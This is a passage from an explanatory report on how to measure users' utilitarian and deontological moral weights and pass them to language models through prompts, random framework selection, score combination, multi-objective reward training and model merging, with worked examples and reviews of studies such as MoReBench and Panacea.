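All of this assumes that people differ along a line from deontology to utilitarianism. Psychologists long assumed this too. They presented sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person prevents greater harm to others. Participants who accepted more of the harmful acts were scored as more utilitarian and, by definition, less deontological. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (2024), a meta-analysis, objects that the two theories are conceptually distinct and need not be inversely related in people's minds.

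Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, measured the two inclinations separately with process dissociation, a method Jacoby introduced in 1991 for memory research. Participants see each dilemma in two versions. In the "incongruent" version of one dilemma, a mother carrying a child falls in front of the car you are driving, and you can avoid them only by swerving into an old lady. A concern for outcomes favours swerving, and an aversion to causing harm opposes it. In the "congruent" version, a group of children replaces the old lady, so both inclinations oppose swerving.

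The model behind the method is simple. With probability U, the outcomes determine the participant's answer. If they don't, then with probability D an aversion to causing harm determines it. If neither does, the participant accepts the harmful act. This gives

P(reject | congruent) = U + (1 − U)D
P(reject | incongruent) = (1 − U)D

and therefore

U = P(reject | congruent) − P(reject | incongruent)
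D = P(reject | incongruent) / (1 − U).

Suppose Ana rejects the harm in all ten congruent dilemmas and in six of the ten incongruent ones. Her U is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and her D is 0.6/0.6 = 1. Ben rejects six congruent harms and four incongruent ones, so his U is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and his D is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Ben scores as more utilitarian on the older measure, because he accepts six of the incongruent harms and Ana accepts four, even though Ana's U is twice his.

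Conway and Gawronski found that giving participants a second mental task lowered U and left D unchanged, while a manipulation designed to increase empathy raised D and left U unchanged. People with a higher D also reported more empathic concern and religiosity, and people with a higher U reported more enjoyment of thinking. Both scores were higher among people who placed more importance on being moral. Conway reports in *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments* that people with antisocial traits such as psychopathy accept more sacrificial harms because their D is lower, not because their U is higher. A designer who inferred weights from sacrificial dilemmas alone could therefore mistake indifference to harm for a commitment to the general welfare.

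*Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) reports that the correlation between the utilitarian score (U) and the deontological score (D) was 0.28 in one of the original studies and not significant in the other two, and that a later meta-analysis of 40 studies put it at 0.10. If people lay on a single line between the two theories, the correlation should be strongly negative. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the formula for D contains U, so a low correlation doesn't establish that two independent processes produce the scores.

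The scores are also too coarse for setting one person's weights. With ten pairs of dilemmas, changing a single answer moves U by 0.1. Researchers can also misclassify dilemmas. In *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* (2024), both inclinations were supposed to oppose the act in a congruent dilemma about abortion, but 78.5 percent of participants accepted it, and the researchers dropped the pair. A later method, the CNI model, adds a general preference for acting or not acting, but a researcher who uses it concedes on Minds Online, a philosophy website, that there are too few dilemmas to fit the model to one person.

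U and D also vary with the type of dilemma. Ludwig and colleagues compared two types. In one, the harm is a side effect, such as splitting the last dose of a drug among five patients when a sixth needs all of it. In the other, the harm is the means, such as taking one patient's organs to save five. D was higher and U was lower when the harm was the means, and also when the participant would inflict the harm directly. Someone's measured position therefore depends partly on which dilemmas the researcher picked.

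### Two parts of utilitarianism

Kahane and colleagues think utilitarianism has two parts in ordinary people's thinking. *Instrumental harm* is the willingness to harm innocent people for the greater good. *Impartial beneficence* is equal concern for everyone's welfare, even at great cost to oneself. Sacrificial dilemmas mainly measure the first, although the second is arguably closer to the core of the theory. Process dissociation doesn't solve this problem, since preferring five survivors to one requires neither self-sacrifice nor concern for distant strangers.

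To measure both parts, they had 960 people rate 77 statements and kept the nine that best separated the two. Five are about beneficence, including one that says we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone whose kidneys have failed. Four are about instrumental harm, including one that says it is permissible to torture an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. The two scores correlated at only 0.14. In a second sample of 282 people, 50 scored above the midpoint on both parts and 118 on neither. The other 114, about 40 percent, accepted only one part of utilitarianism, 67 of them beneficence and 47 instrumental harm. In dilemmas about helping strangers at one's own expense, the beneficence score predicted people's answers fairly well (r = 0.50), while the harm score hardly did (r = 0.07).

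Among 81 graduate students and academics in moral philosophy, by contrast, the two parts were closely correlated. People seem to learn to accept or reject utilitarianism as a package by studying the theory.

The separation may not hold everywhere. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* (2026) used the scale in Chinese and reports its internal consistency, which rises with the correlations among the items. It was 0.79 for beneficence, 0.86 for harm and 0.89 for all nine statements together. A figure of 0.89 for the whole scale would be very unlikely if the two parts were almost unrelated in that sample.

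### What follows for weights that sum to one

Ana's U and D are 0.4 and 1, and Ben's are 0.2 and 0.5. If you rescale each pair to sum to one, both become about 0.29 and 0.71, and the difference between the two people disappears. *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found* (2025) reports average scores of 0.19 for U and 0.47 for D, which add up to 0.66. Rescaling converts these scores to framework weights only roughly, because U is the chance that outcomes determine an answer, while a framework weight measures how much outcomes count relative to duties.

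The loss may not matter for advice. When a model ranks options by a weighted sum, only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, since doubling both weights doubles every total. One number is therefore enough if the user is asking how to settle a conflict between welfare and duty.

It matters more for simulating a person than for advising one, because an adviser has less reason to copy the person's choices. Ben accepts four in ten of the harms that both theories forbid. No pair of framework weights can reproduce this, because an act that scores below its alternative on both theories also scores below it on any weighted sum. A researcher simulating Ben needs a separate strength for each theory and some chance that neither theory affects his choice.

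Utilitarianism causes a different problem because it has two parts, beneficence and harm. *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* (2025) lets researchers either combine all nine ratings or report the two parts separately. Suppose one user gives every beneficence statement 6 out of 7 and every harm statement 2, while another gives them 2 and 7. Both average 4.2, which becomes about 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. One value of αU can't serve both users, because the first supports giving away a kidney and opposes torturing an innocent person, while the second holds the opposite views.

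A designer could keep αU to set how much good justifies breaking a duty, and add a second control for how much strangers count compared with friends. The two can differ in the Saturday case, where someone may care about the shelter's residents as much as about her friend and still think that a promise binds her.

### How precise a user can be

Users' preferences may also be less precise than a number suggests. Bo and colleagues tested this with 14 people and everyday preferences, such as cheap or luxurious gifts. Participants first rated their preferences from 1 to 10, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from −100 to 100. Participants then used three chatbots that set the steering strength in different ways. The first had a slider. The second showed two or three pairs of responses, written at different strengths, and adjusted the strength toward that of the response the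 participant preferred. The third adjusted the strength according to how dissatisfied the participant's messages sounded.

| How the chatbot got its setting | Right direction | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | 86 percent | 27.8 |
| Choices between pairs of responses | 86 percent | 41.4 |
| Tone of the user's messages | 57 percent | 50.1 |

Even with a slider, some people chose a setting on the opposite side of neutral from their own earlier rating. An error of 27.8 points on a range of 200 corresponds to about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. If moral weights were equally imprecise, a user who asked for 0.7 might want anything from 0.56 to 0.84, a range that includes one of the Saturday dilemma's switching points, 0.667. With five positions at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, no weight would be more than 0.125 from the nearest position. On this evidence, a continuous slider gives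 users little that five positions would not. The evidence is thin, though, because the sample was tiny and nobody has shown that people are equally precise about their moral weights and their taste in jewellery.

Bo and colleagues note that users may read the same number differently, which is another reason to offer described positions. "Keep promises unless breaking one would prevent serious harm" is easier to recognise as your own view than a weight of 0.4. A description can also express a view that no single weight captures, such as impartial concern for strangers combined with an absolute ban on harming the innocent. However, the designer has to decide in advance which mixed views are available. For personal advice, a handful of well-written positions seems good enough. A simulation can use finer weights because the researcher sets them directly, without relying on anyone's introspection.

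### Asking directly, or through a questionnaire

Asking users for a number takes seconds and leaves them in charge, but Kahane and colleagues advise against asking laypeople how far they endorse a theory. People often don't know which considerations drive their own judgments, and a principle such as promoting everyone's happiness can sound attractive until they see what it requires. The data support this advice for laypeople, whose agreement with a full statement of utilitarianism correlated at only 0.35 with their scores on the nine items. The correlation was 0.76 for the moral philosophers, who placed themselves on a ten-point scale with a description of each end. A direct question may therefore work for users who know the theories, especially if the designer explains what the ends of the scale mean.

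The nine-item questionnaire takes a few minutes and asks about particular obligations. Turning the result into a weight is harder, because nothing in the scale implies that a rating of 4 out of 7 corresponds to equal weights. The statements also omit much of what users will ask about. Items on truth-telling and promise-keeping formed their own group during development, but Kahane and colleagues left them out because few people think lying or breaking a promise is always wrong. A designer who relied on the published scale would therefore learn almost nothing about how a user sees the promise in the Saturday case.

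### Inferring weights from choices

A user can choose between options in a dilemma without knowing any ethical theory. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness and accepts the scores given for the Saturday options, we can use the switching points to infer a range for αU from her choice.

Suppose she chooses B, which puts her weight above 0.667. The designer then asks about a quieter Saturday, when she could do only half as much good at the shelter. The utilitarian scores fall to 0 for A, 5 for B and 3.5 for C. If w stands for αU, B totals 5w and C totals 3.5w + 6(1 − w), so they tie at w = 0.8. A and C now tie at w = 0.533. If she chooses C this time, her weight lies between 0.533 and 0.8, and the two answers together narrow it to between 0.667 and 0.8.

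The next question should split the remaining range of w in half. If the shelter's good is k times the original amount, B and C are equal at w = 2/(2 + k), so a k of about 0.73 puts the switching point in the middle, at 0.733. This approach, in which each question is the one likely to be most informative given the answers so far, is called active learning. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues discuss it in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*.

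The narrow result depends on the scores being right. Suppose the user thinks half a day's help keeps much less of her promise than the designer assumed, and would give C a deontological score of 3, not 6. All three options then tie at αU = 0.5 and C never wins outright, so her first choice of B shows only that her weight is above 0.5. She may also use a different decision rule. For example, under bargaining over single options with a zero disagreement point, a choice of C is consistent with every mixed weight.

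The user may also answer some questions wrongly. If each answer fits her real weight nine times in ten, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one of the two answers is misleading. Active learning makes this worse, because an early mistake sends all the later questions to the wrong part of the scale. Wording can also affect her answers. In five preregistered studies, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2023, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*) found that equivalent ways of asking can produce different moral judgments. It therefore seems wise to repeat a few questions in different words and report a range to the user.

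### Learning from worked examples

A user could also answer a few dilemmas in full and have the model predict her answers to others. Adams and colleagues' experiment is the closest test of this, although their examples came from a labelled dataset and the profile was a list of target values, not something a user had written.

One study used few-shot comparative regression to choose among chatbot responses to moral questions from Reddit. Each question had at least two responses, which annotators had labelled for six values, such as care and fairness. For each value, the language model gets a definition, five similar questions with scored responses, and all the responses to the new question side by side. It writes a reason and then a score for each response. The program then picks the response whose scores are closest to the target profile.

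Across all 117,649 possible profiles, this method picked the right response 55.1 percent of the time with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 56.2 percent with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Without the examples, they scored 53.2 and 55.8 percent. Random guessing between two responses would score 50 percent, so these gains are small. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 58.9 percent on a sample of 60 profiles, averaged over several runs. It scored 54.8 percent when the researchers instead described the profile in words and let the model choose directly.

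Examples of correct choices are closer to what a user would supply, but adding them to the description in words didn't improve accuracy, which went from 50.1 to 49.4 percent with the small Llama and from 54.1 to 53.7 percent with Mistral. Examples of how to score had helped slightly. If that difference holds more generally, a user should mark how strongly each possible answer reflects duty and welfare as well as picking a favourite. Both models were small, however, and a stronger one might learn more from the same examples.

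Adams and colleagues' targets don't have to sum to one, so the design could distinguish Ana from Ben. But a target is a desired level, not a weight. A response that shows more care than the target is penalized as much as one that falls short by the same amount. Adams and colleagues leave unequal weights on the values to future work.

### When the answers change

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues observe that researchers usually survey each person's moral preferences only once. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) argue that a system should follow a person's legitimate changes of mind and ignore changes that come from inattention or bias. In their data, some participants considered fewer factors over time, while others varied more or less at random.

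A designer can't tell from a changed answer alone which of these happened. If the user chose B on the first Saturday question in March and C in June, averaging the two would give her a weight she may never have held. It is better to show her both answers, with the facts of the case unchanged, and ask which she stands by. If she can't say, a single position described in words is probably a more accurate record of her view than a decimal.

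## Writing the weights into the prompt

Once a designer has a weight from the user, the easiest way to pass it to the model is to write it into the prompt. This needs no training and no access to hidden states, so it also works with commercial models available only through a chat window or an API. It takes minutes to try, so a designer should probably try it first. The result depends a good deal on the form of the instruction.

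### Naming a theory and defining it

The shortest prompt names a framework:

> Answer as a utilitarian. Should I help my friend move on Saturday, as I promised, or go to the shelter?

A prompt like this can reach only the weights 1 and 0. If the designer always names the theory with the larger weight, the system follows the most probable theory. The name also leaves the model to pick a version of the theory. A definition removes that choice:

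> Judge each option only by the good and harm I can expect from it, counting everyone affected equally. A promise matters only through its effects. Should I help my friend move on Saturday, or go to the shelter?

Xu and Sun tested three small open models and found that both kinds of instruction raised the requested framework's score and lowered its rival's.

*MoReBench* includes 150 scenarios that test how well a model reasons within an assigned theory, with 30 for each of five theories. For each scenario, an expert listed the points that good reasoning within the theory should include or avoid, and weighted them by importance. A language model then checked which criteria a response met. Fourteen reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, averaged 65.9 percent on Kantian deontology and 64.8 percent on Bentham's act utilitarianism. They did worse on Aristotelian virtue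 ethics, which starts from good character (58.0 percent), and on Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives morality from agreements between self-interested people (56.7 percent). Scores also varied somewhat more between models on these two theories. On virtue ethics, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9 percent and Qwen3-235B scored 74.7 percent.

A model can reason as a strict Kantian throughout and still score 65 percent because it missed about a third of what the expert wanted. The benchmark does not score the rival theory on the same text, so the score does not show how much of the reasoning belonged to another theory. The main results cover the working that these models write before they answer, but users mostly read the answer. On the benchmark's general dilemmas, a model's score for its working was a poor guide to its score for the answer. The correlation was 0.21, or 0.47 after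 correcting for length, and neither figure was statistically significant. The two theories that matter most for this request are the ones that models handle best, but a designer should check the final answers separately.

*Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025) compared prompts across four sets of moral scenarios and 12 open models with 3 to 123 billion parameters. In each scenario, the model had to choose between two judgments.

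| Prompt | Gain in accuracy over asking for the judgment alone |
|---|---|
| Give reasons, then judge | 3.6 points |
| Reason from a stated list of values and the ethics of care | 3.7 points |
| Reason from first principles | 7.3 points |

Adding a value system and an ethical theory therefore gained 0.1 points over asking only for reasons. But accuracy here means agreement with the datasets' labels. A model that obeyed a utilitarian instruction would be marked wrong wherever the label reflected a duty, so these gains are a poor measure of whether the models followed the theory in the prompt. The paper is also inconsistent about model size. According to its introduction, small and medium-sized models benefit disproportionately from such prompts, but according to its regression analysis, larger ones benefit more.

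### Rankings, the earlier approach

Researchers put moral instructions into prompts before anyone tried expressing them as percentages. Rao, Khandelwal and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment*, argued that developers should not train one set of values into a model that people everywhere will use for different purposes. They wanted the model to reason from an "ethical policy" in the prompt. These policies ranked principles, such as loyalty over impartiality.

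One of their dilemmas concerns Monica, who finished a joint research project after her friend Aisha fell ill. Aisha asks to be first author because her PhD applications may depend on it. ChatGPT advised Monica to refuse. When it was told that Monica valued other people's well-being above her professional responsibilities, it replied that she might consider agreeing, but still argued that she should keep first authorship.

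Rao and colleagues tested five OpenAI models on four dilemmas with 18 rankings each. They paired every ranking with its reverse, so a model that ignored the rankings would be right about half the time. GPT-3 was right in 53 percent of cases, GPT-3.5-turbo (the model behind ChatGPT) in 68 percent, text-davinci-003 in 83 percent and GPT-4 in 93 percent. The researchers decided the correct answers themselves, and none of their five human annotators agreed with more than 51 of the 72. GPT-4's score may therefore depend on how often it interprets a sentence as these researchers do, as well as on how well it reasons.

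The more useful finding for a prompt writer is that GPT-4 followed specific rankings more accurately than abstract ones. With rankings of consequentialist principles, it was right every time when the ranking mentioned the particular people involved or their kind of relationship (e.g. "loyalty towards a friend"), and in 83 percent of cases when it ranked only abstract principles. A prompt writer should therefore expect more errors with "duty over welfare" than with "promises to friends over help for strangers".

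In a related 2024 study, Zhou and colleagues guided a model's reasoning with whole moral theories. According to Yuan and colleagues, the study showed that starting from a theory makes the model's judgments easier to explain and lets the values vary.

A ranking of two principles determines which one takes priority, but not how much of the other it takes to reverse the result. Weights of 0.6 and 0.9 produce the same ranking, so ranking is still a form of binary control.

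### Stating the numbers

The obvious way to get graded control is to write the percentages down:

> Give utilitarian considerations 70 percent of the weight and deontological considerations 30 percent. Should I help my friend move on Saturday, or go to the shelter?

A weight written into the prompt can be read in several ways, such as a share of the reasons or a multiplier in a weighted sum of scores, and the model has to guess which one the user meant.

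Yuan and colleagues tested a prompt of this kind as a baseline for their own method, which edits hidden states. They gave the model the two weights as percentages, told it to "break close cases in favor of the higher-weight framework", and forbade it to mention the weights. The model had to judge whether the narrator of an everyday dilemma had behaved acceptably and give its reasons in one sentence. That sentence had to begin "From a", followed by the main framework the model relied on, either deontology or utilitarianism.

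They scored each response by the probabilities of the next word after "From a". If "utilitarianism" has a probability of 0.6 and "deontology" 0.2, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75 percent utilitarian. They averaged the scores over 495 dilemmas from Reddit, for two models with about 7 billion parameters. The paper gives deviations from the requested weights, so the shares below are those weights plus the deviations.

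| Requested αU, percent | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| 90 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| 80 | 99.0 | 99.8 |
| 70 | 90.8 | 99.4 |
| 60 | 76.4 | 98.8 |
| 50 | 36.8 | 89.1 |
| 40 | 9.6 | 75.4 |
| 30 | 2.9 | 44.4 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 8.3 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On Llama, the score runs from 0 to 100 and, in Yuan and colleagues' own check, almost never falls when the requested weight rises, so their description of the prompt as "largely insensitive" seems wrong. Llama behaves like a switch, with most of the change between requested weights of 40 and 60 percent. The average error over the eleven settings is 15.1 points for Llama and 17.4 for Vicuna. A perfect switch, with a score of 0 below 50 percent, 50 at 50 percent and 100 above it, would have an average error of 18.2.

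The instruction encourages this behaviour. It requires the model to name one main framework and to decide close cases in favour of the heavier one, so a model that names utilitarianism nine times out of ten at a weight of 70 seems to be following it. The prompt doesn't specify a 70 percent share. The output format also rules out a mixed answer, because Yuan and colleagues counted any response that analysed the case under both frameworks as a failure to follow instructions. The experiment therefore shows that this prompt gives poor calibration on this score, but not whether a prompt that described the desired mixture would do better.

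By interpolation between the settings, Llama crosses 50 percent at a requested weight of about 53, and Vicuna at about 32. The difference may arise because Vicuna leaned further toward utilitarianism when the prompt gave no weights, at 81 percent against Llama's 62. Since the scores rise steadily with the requested weight, a designer could correct for the difference with a lookup table. To get a share of 70 percent, the program would request a weight of about 58 from Llama and about 38 from Vicuna. But the curve is steep there, so changing Llama's requested weight by one point moves the result by about four. The table would also need redoing for every model and probably for every kind of dilemma.

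Both models date from 2023, and their results are weak evidence about how current models treat a percentage. *MoReBench* and Xu and Sun used much newer models, but they tested whole theories, not weights between them. The baseline is easy to rerun on a newer model, and the new prompt should ask for the quantity that the scorer measures. For a share of reasons, it might read:

> Give ten considerations, seven about people's welfare and three about duties, and then recommend one option.

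Anyone can check the result by counting. If the user has instead chosen a position described in words, such as keeping promises unless breaking one would prevent serious harm, the designer can put that description in the prompt without the number.

### Drawing the framework at random

Where the weight means a share of answers, the model never needs to see it. A program draws a random number between 0 and 1, sends the utilitarian prompt if the number is below αU, and otherwise sends the deontological one:

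> [Sent in 70 percent of cases] Judge the options only by their expected effects on everyone's welfare.
>
> [Sent in 30 percent of cases] Judge the options only by the duties I owe and the rights of the people involved.

The program should make the random draw, not the model. A model that always picks its most probable token gives the same answer to the same prompt, even when instructed to choose at random. If it samples its tokens, the proportions depend on its own probabilities, which can be far from the numbers in the prompt, as the table above shows.

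Calibration then depends only on how reliably the model obeys each pure instruction. If the utilitarian prompt produces a utilitarian answer with probability a, and the deontological prompt a deontological one with probability b, the expected share of utilitarian answers is

αU·a + (1 − αU)·(1 − b).

If a and b are both 0.95, a request for 0.7 gives 0.68. On Yuan and colleagues' score, Llama's prompts for 100 and 0 percent were almost perfectly reliable. A program that chose randomly between those two prompts would have an expected score within 0.03 points of the target at every setting. The score from a single run over 495 dilemmas would still vary by about two points by chance.

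This result weakens the case for using such a score as evidence of graded control. Choosing randomly between two extreme prompts matches the requested weight almost exactly, even though no single answer reflects a 70 percent weighting. A more complex method needs some other justification, such as making individual answers more balanced.

The random draw is enough for a researcher simulating a population in which 70 percent of people are utilitarians and the rest are deontologists. For a person seeking advice, the program should at least keep the same draw for the whole conversation. Otherwise the user might read that she should go to the shelter, ask how to tell her friend, and then read that she must not go.

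### Analysing the case first and combining afterwards

A longer prompt separates the moral analysis from the weighting:

> List the realistic options. Score each from 0 to 10 for the welfare I can expect it to produce. Then score each from 0 to 10 for how well it respects the duties I owe. Multiply the welfare scores by 0.7 and the duty scores by 0.3, add them, and recommend the option with the highest total.

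This prompt implements expected choiceworthiness. A designer who prefers bargaining can replace the last sentence with the Nash formula, and one who believes in absolute duties can add a step that removes forbidden options before scoring. Because the prompt states the decision rule, the user knows what 70 percent means. The two 0-to-10 scales still set an exchange rate between the theories.

Splitting the work is safer. One call to the model lists the options, another scores them for welfare, and a third scores them for duty. The weights appear in none of these prompts, and the program uses them to combine the scores. If the prompt for scoring duties included "70 percent utilitarian", the model might lower those scores, and the weight would then count twice. There is also some reason not to let the model combine the scores. *MoReBench* groups its criteria for general dilemmas into five kinds,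 and the fourteen models it tested did worst on the criteria about integrating conflicting considerations, with each model meeting between 27 and 65 percent of them.

Its researchers also noticed that Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, in their reasoning, often surveyed the considerations with detachment and recommended a "nuanced compromise". A model with that habit might tell the Saturday user to split the day whatever the weight. On the scores used earlier, this would be correct at 0.5 and wrong at 0.9, so a tester who tried only middling weights would not notice the problem.

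With separate scoring, the formula applies the weights exactly, so any errors come from the scores. These errors matter a lot in close cases. With the earlier scores, going to the shelter (B) beats splitting the day (C) by 7 to 6.7 at a weight of 0.7. If the model gives C a welfare score of 8 instead of 7, C rises to 7.4 and wins. Scoring each option several times and averaging would reduce the noise, and the program can flag near ties for the user.

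Finally, the model must turn the winning option into advice. At this step it may revert to its default position, as ChatGPT did with Monica. The designer should check that the advice matches the program's result.

### Limits in use

A prompt is easier to inspect than a change to a model's parameters. A user who writes her own weights can read them, correct them and use them with another model. She loses these abilities if the developer sets the weights in hidden instructions, particularly if those instructions forbid the model to mention them, as Yuan and colleagues' prompt does. That ban makes sense in an experiment, where a stated percentage could bias the score, but in a product a user may receive advice weighted 90 percent toward utilitarianism without knowing that the setting exists. Displaying the weights beside the answer would inform her without relying on the model to report them.

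In a long conversation, the instruction may also lose influence as more text follows it. Suppose the user sets 70 percent on Monday and then spends forty messages describing how her friend once let her down. The model may then give the duty less weight. That would be reasonable if the story bears on what she owes, but not if the cause is that the instruction is now a small part of the text. The experiments don't show how often this happens. Chakraborty and colleagues list their single-turn design as a limitation, and Rao and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues also posed one dilemma at a time. Repeating the instruction before each moral question is an easy precaution. If a program stores the weights and does the arithmetic itself, the weights stay fixed, though the scores it receives may still drift. A designer can test for drift by giving the model the same dilemma in a fresh conversation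 and again after fifty unrelated messages.

The weights may also conflict with the developer's instructions. For example, a medical service might forbid the model to recommend concealing a diagnosis from a patient, and a user who asks for pure utilitarianism might describe a case in which concealment would do the most good. Developers usually expect their instructions to take priority, so the model should not recommend concealment, whatever the weights are. It should also tell the user that it has set their weights aside on this point. If it presents a deontological answer as the utilitarian one, it misleads the user about both the case and the theory.

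Training can also make a model less responsive to the weights in a prompt. Rao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback, followed their rankings less often than text-davinci-003. They suspect that the extra training made it more rigid, though the two models may differ in other ways. In another of their dilemmas, Rajesh can get a home near his work by deceiving neighbours whose cultural beliefs he would offend, or he can live further away. GPT-4 was told that Rajesh put compassion for those beliefs above justice, but it still advised him to take the home, explaining that he could keep his own diet while respecting his neighbours. Averaged over the five models, accuracy on rankings of virtues was 42 percent in this dilemma and 88 percent in Monica's. A designer who tests a prompt only on dilemmas where the model readily supports either side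 could therefore overestimate how well it follows the weights.

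## Training a model to accept weights

A developer who can change a model's parameters can also train it on many settings of the weights, so that it learns how a request for 70 percent should change its answers. Ordinary training builds in a single setting. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows that when labellers with different priorities judge the same training data and the developer pools their labels, the model learns the average of their weights. If half the labels come from people at αU = 0.9 and half from people at 0.3, the model learns 0.6, a weight that none of the labellers holds and no user can adjust. *Panacea* instead keeps a separate reward for each objective and combines the rewards once the weights are known.

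### The weighted sum of rewards

A reward is a number that scores an answer. In reinforcement learning, the training program adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with high rewards become more likely. If rU and rD are the utilitarian and deontological rewards for answer y to question x, the simplest combination is

r(x, y) = αU·rU(x, y) + αD·rD(x, y).

This is the formula for expected choiceworthiness, with rewards in place of the theories' scores. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, because a model that only chases reward may learn to write odd text that happens to score well. With the penalty, the ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

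p₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ),

where p₀ is the original model's probability for that answer and β is the strength of the penalty.

How much a weight changes the model's recommendations depends on β. In the Saturday dilemma, the totals at αU = 0.7 were 3 for keeping the promise (A), 7 for the shelter (B) and 6.7 for splitting the day (C). Suppose the original model recommends each option equally often. With β = 1, the ideal trained model recommends B 57 percent of the time, C 42 percent and A 1 percent. With β = 0.1, it recommends B 95 percent of the time and C 5 percent. The user's request is the same in both cases and gives no reason to prefer either value of β.

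### Compromises that the sum skips

A weighted sum can also fail to select a compromise whatever the weights are, as it did when option C scored only 4 on each scale. As another example, suppose a patient has an important exam tomorrow, and her doctor asks a model whether to give her a distressing diagnosis today.

| Advice | Utilitarian reward | Deontological reward | Total at αU = 0.3 | Total at 0.5 | Total at 0.7 |
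|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her everything now | 1 | 9 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Say nothing until after the exam | 8 | 2 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Tell her part now and the rest later | 4 | 5 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.3 |

The partial answer is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative scores higher on one theory without scoring lower on the other. But it beats full disclosure only when αU is above 0.571, and it beats silence only when αU is below 0.429, so no value of αU makes it the best of the three. On a graph of the two rewards, it lies below the straight line between the other two answers. A weighted sum can select only points on the edge of the convex hull, the shape enclosed by all the points and the lines between them. If the partial answer scored 5 and 6, it would lie above the line and be the best answer when αU is between 0.429 and 0.571.

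Zhong and colleagues prove that a weighted sum can recover every Pareto-optimal trade-off. This is consistent with the example because their proof lets the model choose at random between two ways of answering. A fair coin toss between full disclosure and silence has average rewards of 4.5 and 5.5, which are higher than the partial answer's rewards under both theories, so the partial answer is no longer Pareto-optimal when rewards are averaged. But the patient still hears either everything or nothing, so a developer who wants each individual answer to be a compromise needs a different formula.

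*Panacea* offers the Tchebycheff function as an alternative to the sum. It multiplies each answer's shortfall from the best available reward on each theory by that theory's weight, then picks the answer whose larger weighted shortfall is smallest. Here the best rewards are 8 and 9. Full disclosure falls 7 short on the utilitarian reward, silence falls 7 short on the deontological one, and the partial answer falls 4 short on both. At even weights, the larger weighted shortfall is 3.5 for full disclosure, 3.5 for silence and 2 for the partial answer, so the partial answer wins, as it does for any αU between 0.364 and 0.636. Zhong and colleagues find the function less suitable for reinforcement learning because the highest possible reward can be hard to determine. Like the sum, it also needs a common unit for the two theories.

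*UC-MOA* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum with a library of curved utility functions, each of which trades the rewards off differently. The user's weights select one function, and the prompt contains only that function's index, since language models often handle raw numbers badly. Twelve raters compared the method's answers to five prompts with those of a model that reads target rewards as numbers. They preferred *UC-MOA* in 46 of 60 comparisons, but five prompts are too few to establish much. Users can choose from only as many settings as the library has functions, though this may not matter if they can't state their weights precisely anyway.

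### Putting the weights in the prompt during training

A model that hasn't been trained to use weights has no learned rule for interpreting "70 percent" in a prompt. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) train a model to use such numbers in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to make a model more likely to write the preferred response and less likely to write the other. One training step applied to moral theories would go as follows.

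1. The program draws a pair of weights at random, say (0.7, 0.3), and writes them at the start of the prompt.
2. The model writes two answers to the question.
3. A separate reward model for each theory scores both answers without seeing the weights.
4. The program computes the two weighted totals and labels the answer with the higher total as preferred.
5. A DPO update shifts the model toward that answer.

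Suppose the first answer scores 0.9 on welfare and 0.2 on duty, and the second scores 0.6 and 0.8. With weights of 0.7 on welfare and 0.3 on duty, the totals are 0.69 and 0.66, so the program picks the first answer. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the totals are 0.62 and 0.68, so it picks the second. The pair's label therefore flips at αU = 2/3, and the model can learn both labels only by using the weights.

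How the program draws the weights affects what the model learns. When Gupta and colleagues drew mostly extreme weights in a task that set helpfulness against harmlessness, the model learned to be either helpful or harmless and could not balance the two. Llama-2 showed the same switch-like behaviour with percentages in its prompt. When they drew mostly middling weights in a summarisation task, the model produced nearly the same trade-off whatever weights it was given. A developer using moral weights would have to check for both failures, and the right distribution may differ between kinds of dilemma.

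Gupta and colleagues list several related methods that also train one model and put the objectives in the prompt. Controllable preference optimisation needs training responses with a score on every objective, which are rare because most datasets cover only one. Directional preference alignment has the model write several responses, keeps those that score well, and fine-tunes the model on them. *Steerable Alignment with Conditional Multiobjective Preference Optimization* (Manyika, 2024) also trains one model that users can steer along attributes such as helpfulness and humour. In the experiments, the model's responses were preferable to those of separate models trained for each attribute.

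### Merging separately trained models

A developer can also train one model per theory and average their parameters. This method, called rewarded soups, uses

θ = αU·θU + αD·θD,

where θU and θD are the parameters of the two trained models. If a particular parameter is 0.2 in the utilitarian model and 0.6 in the deontological one, it becomes 0.32 at αU = 0.7. Both models must start from the same original, or the average is likely to be useless.

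Alignment vectors are closely related. The developer subtracts the original parameters θ₀ from each trained model's parameters and adds back a fraction of each difference:

θ = θ₀ + αU·(θU − θ₀) + αD·(θD − θ₀).

When the weights sum to one, the θ₀ terms cancel and this produces the same model as the soup. The two methods differ only when the weights don't sum to one. For example, low weights on both theories would leave the model closer to its original behaviour.

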